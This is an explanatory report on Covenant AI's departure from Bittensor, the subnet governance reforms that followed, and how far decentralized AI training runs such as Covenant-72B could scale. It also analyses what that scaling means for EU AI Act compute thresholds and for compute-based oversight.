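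Reports of Covenant AI's own sale disagree about what it sold. Yellow wrote that the company sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, on the open market. TAO Daily wrote that it sold subnet tokens for TAO, citing blockchain records of two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, within hours of the announcement, and a wallet that then held about 37,213 TAO and almost no subnet tokens. Community members identified the wallet as Dare's.

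Exchanging subnet tokens for TAO directly hurts holders of those tokens, but does not by itself put any TAO up for sale. Even if Dare later sold the TAO for dollars, $10 million was only about 0.3% of TAO's $3.5 billion market value. The announcement probably lowered TAO's price more than the sale did.

The records support the claim that Dare cashed out of the subnets before most holders could react. They do not show whether Dare left in order to do this or did it as a result of leaving. A founder who believed that one person could undermine the subnets would also have had reason to sell.

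### The reforms that followed

Within hours of Dare's statement, Steeves announced a new rule for owning subnets, called conviction. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* reports that he presented the details on 15 April. Owners lock up their tokens for a fixed period, so investors can see in advance when an owner is preparing to leave. Anyone else who locks up enough tokens can take over the subnet.

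Locking began in May. Bittensor's *Releases*, the official list of upgrades, dates conviction-based ownership to July. In August, Bittensor set the takeover threshold at 18%, up from the 10% in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Since October, owners have also been able to choose how to split their subnet's rewards, as long as miners get at least 33%.

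Conviction could make another sudden sale like Dare's harder, but it gives control to whoever has enough money to lock up. It does not affect the three keys that can change the network.

Reform of those keys has been slower. In May, Steeves promised to introduce a new voting system by summer and eventually dissolve the Foundation. TAO Daily reported that the first version of the software was already complete. But in June, Taostats' *Decentralized governance* (2026) said the code was not final, and a new roadmap from Steeves set December 2027 as the date for full decentralization, according to Miller's *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization* (2026). The system was not live in August, and Bittensor's list of upgrades still did not include it in November.

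Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes how it would work:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 large validators and subnet owners then have one to two days to object. The change takes effect unless at least 51% vote against it.

This would be an improvement, because the Triumvirate could no longer act alone. But nothing could pass without its approval, and the reviewers would have little time to organize a majority against a change. Until those seats are filled, the review would add no check. The reviewers would also be major stakeholders, so the concentration that Lui and Sun measured could carry over into the new system.

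### Subnet 3 without Covenant AI

TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* describes Steeves's replacement for Templar on Subnet 3, a new system whose first model launched on 13 April, four days after Dare's announcement. Steeves had talked of letting token holders elect new management through the conviction system, but it did not exist yet, so they cannot have chosen the new team that way.

In Teutonic, each miner takes the current best model, trains it independently and submits the result as a challenger. Validators test both models on the same text, and the challenger replaces the current best only if its loss is lower by a statistically reliable margin. This avoids Gauntlet's problem of judging small, noisy updates, and miners do not have to exchange pseudo-gradients. The drawback is that miners do not pool their computing power to train one model. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*,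 only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded in the first contest, from June to August 2026, and the network discarded the other 91%.

The contest produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model that scored 75.3 on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B, and beat it on ten of 11 tests. That is impressive for a model about one-eighth the size, but it is weak evidence that Teutonic's method is better. Miners could train on any text they liked, and Dendrite Holdings does not name the 12 datasets used in the contest or report checking them for test questions. The smaller model also has a newer design. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a 110-billion-parameter successor exists as a starting point with random parameters. Steeves has announced plans for a trillion-parameter model.

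Dare said in April that Covenant AI would continue its work outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released another model or started another large run. Some research did continue, and the SparseLoCo team published a revised version of its paper in July.

The model outlasted the partnership, since anyone can download the weights and Covenant AI cannot withdraw the copies people already have. The subnet also survived, and within days miners started reviving all three of Covenant AI's subnets from their open-source code. But Subnet 3 has not repeated the kind of joint training that produced Covenant-72B. Steeves, who had helped design Gauntlet, took over the subnet, so control passed from one central team to another.

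The split came after pre-training had ended, so nobody knows whether the run would have survived it. Peers could have continued from a public checkpoint with the open-source code, but someone would have had to run the main validator and persuade the others to follow it. The peers would also have had to cover the cost of their chips while the token they were paid in was losing value. Covenant AI had needed to repair the validator and change the training plan during the run, and a group of strangers would have needed someone with the skill to make such decisions and the authority to get every peer to adopt them.

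## Estimating how large such runs can grow, and what that means for AI rules

Covenant-72B is still the largest known training run over the internet on computers with separate owners. The largest runs at leading AI companies use roughly 2,000 times as much computing power. Decentralized runs would close this gap in five or six years if they grew as fast as they did until 2025, but no run in 2026 kept up that pace. They could cause problems for AI rules much sooner, because the legal thresholds are far below the size of the leading companies' largest runs.

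### The runs so far

The FLOP figures below come from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Lidin and colleagues describe the first two runs and their admission rules. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives the dates and token counts of that company's runs.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Whitelisted participants |
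| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Whitelisted participants |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | The public |
| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to early 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with about eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | The public, after a software check |
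| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | No outsiders |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | The public |

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least computing power, about one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's. Macrocosmos, which runs another Bittensor subnet, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. Like 0G Labs' 107-billion-parameter run, it was a short test of a method, although it used real internet connections between five data centers in the United States. In May, the subnet Chutes had already demonstrated training of a larger model, with 176 billion parameters, on four connected machines, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. Victor does not report how much text that model processed. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, still calls Orion the largest distributed pre-training run over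 the open internet.

Teutonic-I, the model from Subnet 3's summer contest, is missing from the table because nobody has published how much text the miners used. An 8.6-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 9.3 trillion tokens to match the total computation used to train Covenant-72B. That seems unlikely for a ten-week contest, but the published information does not rule it out.

### The trillion-parameter run that was announced

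After Covenant AI left, Steeves promised a much larger training run for Subnet 3. "We are going to train 1 Trillion," he wrote on Discord, according to The TAO Daily. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the run would take about four weeks and coincide with US regulators' review of a TAO-based investment fund.

There is no sign that this run took place. In May, TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* described work on a 24-billion-parameter model. The summer contest then produced the 8.6-billion-parameter model, and its 110-billion-parameter successor still had random parameters in August. According to greyAll, the successor is a mixture of experts and uses about 7.3 billion parameters per token, a tenth as many as Covenant-72B.

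The schedule was never realistic for a dense model. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B took, and the schedule allowed less than a third of the time. The subnet would have needed about 800 times as much computing power at once. A mixture of experts that used 4% of its parameters for each token would still have needed more than 30 times as much computing power to process the same text in that time.

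### Why one company's linked data centers are different

Large AI companies also train models at several sites, but mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training by one company at several sites "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes the computing power without a central coordinator. They cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained in more than one data center.

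Core Automation's two-site run of November 2026 belongs with these. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the company as a new lab that aims to automate its own research. A company that links its own clusters must deal with slow connections, as Covenant AI did. But it knows who operates every machine, so it doesn't need to test updates for cheating or pay participants in tokens to stay. It can also choose its chips and lease dedicated fiber between its sites, and regulators know whom to contact. Such a run can be technically impressive, but it is little evidence of whether strangers can train a model together.

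Covenant-72B does not fully meet the stricter definition either, because Covenant AI coordinated the run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, and that is also true of the later runs in the table.

### Where the 20-fold growth rate comes from

Clark (January 2026) reported in *Import AI 439* that decentralized training runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest AI companies' runs. His source, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), drew on more than 100 papers and found that the computing power behind decentralized projects had increased 600,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI considered training at the scale of the leading companies technically feasible over the internet, but did not expect decentralized developers to gather enough chips for it this decade.

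A growth rate measured from very small experiments is a poor guide to how fast runs will grow once they cost millions of dollars. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 and finished about 14 months later. That is roughly sixfold growth a year, barely faster than growth at the leading companies. If runs had grown 20-fold a year from early 2026, someone should have completed one of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. The largest later run in the table, Pluralis-8B, used less than a hundredth of that. A bigger run may be under way, and one year is a short time, but the evidence so far suggests a slowdown.

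Prime Intellect's choices suggest the same conclusion. The company behind INTELLECT-1 trained its later and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated Templar's speed. It put the network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centers. Training Covenant-72B would have taken six days at that speed, but it took at least 91. The network's average useful speed was therefore at most 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, closer to 5,000 times slower than those data centers. Epoch AI's estimate is close to the maximum 8-bit speed of 195 B200s, so it may be the chips' theoretical speed.

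### How long catching up would take

AI companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, so the size of the largest current runs is uncertain. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1,000 to 2,700 times less than these figures.

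If both sides grow at steady rates, the time to close the gap is:

- Years = log(gap) ÷ log(decentralized growth ÷ leading companies' growth)
- For a 10²⁷ FLOP run: log(2,083) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.5 years

The table assumes that the leading companies' runs keep growing fivefold a year.

| Growth of decentralized runs per year | Years to catch up from 5 × 10²⁶ | From 10²⁷ | From 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
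| 20-fold | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 6-fold | 38 | 42 | 43 |

The result depends far more on the growth rate than on which model is the largest. At sixfold growth, roughly the pace from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the gap would last for decades.

Even the 5.5-year figure implies that a decentralized run would need an implausibly large share of the world's AI chips. It would have to match the leading companies' runs, which would have reached about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, so a decentralized run growing 20-fold a year would need a share of the world's chips that rises sixfold every year. Starting from Covenant-72B's small share, and assuming that its chips were used just as efficiently, it would need about a sixth of all AI chips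 in the world by mid-2032. The largest single data center had less than 2% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to judge how large a training run could realistically be. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is over 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to what GPT-4 needed. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload, so a training run on the same machines would probably achieve less. Epoch AI also looked at Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train a language model, but the same money could buy AI hardware for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

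From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that fast growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Growth would last three to six years at about fourfold a year, which is too slow to catch up.

### What would have to grow

The table scales up Covenant-72B's figures to a hypothetical run that trains a dense model with 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 91 days, using Covenant AI's method and 20 tokens per parameter.

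| | Covenant-72B | Run with 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 58 trillion tokens |
| B200 chips per peer | 8 | About 320 |
| Selected peers per round | 16.9 | About 890 |
| Size of one message | 2 gigabytes | 79 gigabytes |
| Downloads per peer and round | 32 gigabytes | About 70,000 gigabytes |
| Text per inner step, all peers | 5.9 million tokens | About 310 million tokens |

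Every peer holds a complete copy of the model, so a model 40 times as large would require 40 times the memory per peer, or 320 B200s, which few people could supply. The network would also need hundreds of such peers, and adding peers makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from Google's DiLoCo experiments that going from one peer to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 890 peers would need nearly four times as much computing power to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested DiLoCo or SparseLoCo with nearly that many peers at this scale.

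Pipeline parallelism, which DiLoCoX also uses, avoids the memory problem. Macrocosmos split Orion-100B into 16 stages linked over the internet and compressed the data passing between them 64-fold, from 141 megabytes to 2.2 megabytes. A contributor needed only a single A100, which rents for about $1.25 an hour. Cruz estimates that a Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 an hour.

This makes joining a run cheaper, but it doesn't clearly make training cheaper. Orion's 48 chips cost $60 an hour and processed about 9,000 tokens per second, which is 5.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. A Covenant-72B peer performed about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ for $50 an hour, so the cost per operation is about the same. At the cheaper B200 price of $3.40 an hour, Covenant AI's approach costs roughly half as much per operation as Orion's.

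**Bandwidth.** Epoch AI is optimistic, estimating that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's method train a model eight times as large over the same connections. That would take 64 times as much computing, because the larger model would also need eight times as much text. Sending updates in the background could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together, these steps would bring a training run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 times as much as Covenant-72B but still far below 10²⁷.

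SparseLoCo compresses more heavily than that, but its downloads grow with every peer added. Even at 500 megabytes per second, the more generous reading of Covenant AI's limits, downloading 70,000 gigabytes would take 39 hours after 20 minutes of computing. With about 300 peers, downloads for a model the size of Covenant-72B would take as long as the computing. Regional servers could average the messages first and pass on only the result, but peers would then have to trust those servers or find a way to check the averages.

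**Batch size.** The batch is the text used in each training step. A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, but past a certain point the extra precision hardly improves the step. Epoch AI assumes that the useful batch size grows with the 0.3 power of the amount of training text. Under that assumption, 52 times as much text would justify a batch about three times as large, but keeping the same number of steps would require one 52 times as large. A team could take more steps with smaller batches, but that would require either longer rounds, which SparseLoCo handles poorly, or more exchanges over connections that are already too slow.

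**Rewards.** Renting the chips for Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.5 million over 91 days at the low-end price. A run 2,083 times the size would cost about $3 billion, or $33 million a day. At the high token price after the podcast, Covenant-72B's peers would have received about $50,000 a day. TAO's market value was about $3.5 billion after Covenant AI left in April. Bitcoin shows that a cryptocurrency can pay for hardware on this scale, but Bittensor would have to become far more valuable, and its token holders would have to accept spending much of that value on a single model.

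These estimates are for a dense model, and a mixture of experts would change several of them. Better methods could also remove some of the limits. But together, the estimates make it hard to believe that adding peers to the Covenant-72B system would produce a run as large as today's largest.

Reinforcement learning may be easier than pre-training to distribute across many machines. Most of the computation goes into generating answers for the model to learn from, which machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model and without exchanging gradients. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model, used four times as much computing power to generate answers as to train on them. Decentralized projects could therefore contribute more to improving existing open models than to pre-training new ones.

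### Covenant-72B under the EU's thresholds

The computing power used to train a model is a convenient basis for regulation because developers can estimate it in advance and it roughly indicates what the model can do. Under the European Commission's guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a model that generates text normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

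Covenant-72B's training compute is nearly five times the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and about 1/21 of the higher one. Including the work that Gauntlet rejected would raise the total to at most 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, without changing its category. Consilience is also above the lower threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and the Pluralis runs are below it.

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. For Covenant-72B this is most likely Covenant AI, which designed the run, chose the training text and published the model. The peers resemble suppliers of computing power, and the Opentensor Foundation neither designed nor released the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider when several parties develop a model together, although the group itself may be considered the provider.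 No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

Models with open licenses are exempt from some of the duties at the lower level, but their providers still have to publish a summary of the training content. Covenant AI could do this for the text it assigned, though it couldn't be sure that every peer used only that text. It would be harder for Dendrite Holdings, which published Teutonic-I, because independent miners trained that model on text they chose themselves, and Dendrite may not know what they used.

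The duties above 10²⁵ FLOP fit permissionless training even less well. A provider can hardly protect a model from theft when every peer has a complete copy. This could become a practical problem fairly soon, since decentralized runs would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within about a year at 20-fold annual growth, or in less than two years at sixfold. At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, a run of that size would require about $31 million in chip rental, which a successful token could plausibly cover.

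### How dispersed training could weaken oversight

Thresholds are only useful if regulators can find out who exceeds them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explains that computing power has seemed a good place to start regulating because it can be detected, measured, and withheld, and because its supply chain is concentrated. The largest runs use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, and a building that needs that much is difficult to hide, whereas a Covenant-72B peer draws roughly 14 kilowatts.

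Kryś and colleagues identify several problems that could arise if training moves out of large data centers. A developer might divide a run so that no single cloud company sees enough of it to report. More groups could build capable models. And in a network with no central operator, there might be nobody a government could order to stop a dangerous run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect the largest runs within a decade if dispersed training continues to scale. It also discusses Mueller's more radical objection that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so controlling it in general would mean controlling nearly all computing.

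These runs are still small. At Covenant-72B's size, spreading the chips out makes little difference to detection, because a conventional cluster with 200 B200s would also escape notice by anyone looking for giant data centers. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training does not reduce the computing a model needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that decentralized developers invent. Epoch AI also expects the largest companies to lead, but thinks that decentralized projects limit which models regulators can reach by watching large data centers.

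A model's danger depends on what it can do rather than its rank, so the distance to the largest runs is only partly reassuring. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 200 times Covenant-72B's total, a much smaller gap than 2,000 times. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Anthropic's training methods and data are far better than Covenant AI's, so a decentralized run of the same size would not produce an equally capable model today. But training methods improve and spread, and a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach each year.

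Another reply is that serious runs need high-end chips, which governments can trace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and requiring owners to register clusters that exceed a certain amount of computing power or memory.

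This argument is convincing for Covenant-72B, whose peers all needed B200s, but less so for systems that accept consumer hardware. Pluralis says Node0-7.5B used more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. The company's 8.6-billion-parameter run had 330 machines in total. If computing power scaled with the number of machines, about 120,000 such machines could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Folding@home had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. But the practical obstacles to training a model on so many home computers are much greater than those to simulating proteins, and no one has come close to overcoming them.

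Permissionless runs are also very visible. Covenant AI had to advertise to find peers, and it left a public record of their contributions on a blockchain. A secret project could not recruit strangers this way. A regulator could have watched the whole Covenant-72B run, but watching would not have given it control. The obvious way to stop the run would have been to approach Covenant AI, Cloudflare or the operator of the main validator. The run was easy to oversee largely because it was not very decentralized, and developers who remove those central points will also remove the places where a government could intervene.

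### Whether it would spread control over AI

Clark sees decentralized training as a "political technology". In his account, about five companies can afford to compete at the frontier of AI development, and perhaps ten will be able to in the coming years. Universities, governments and independent groups can't, but they could pool their chips. When he wrote about Covenant-72B in March, Clark said AI development could shift from a few dominant companies to "a larger federated collective" if decentralized runs catch up.

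Kryś and colleagues mention other benefits. Hospitals or companies that do not want to hand over their data could train on it locally and share only the updates. Cheap, collectively owned models might also keep people and countries from depending on a handful of providers.

The opposing worry is that spreading control over AI also spreads dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, it would be safer for a few accountable companies to have it than for thousands of anonymous peers to have copies that nobody can recall. Kryś and colleagues do not take a side, but suggest judging decentralized training by how much it adds to the risk from what is already available.

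By that standard, Covenant-72B added very little risk, because much better open models already existed. Decentralized training would matter more if the companies that now publish their models stopped, because it might then become the main source of new open models. Its benefits also depend on how a run is organized. Covenant-72B's peers gained almost no say in how the run was conducted. A federation of universities could let its members vote on such decisions, but the training method itself would not give them that right.
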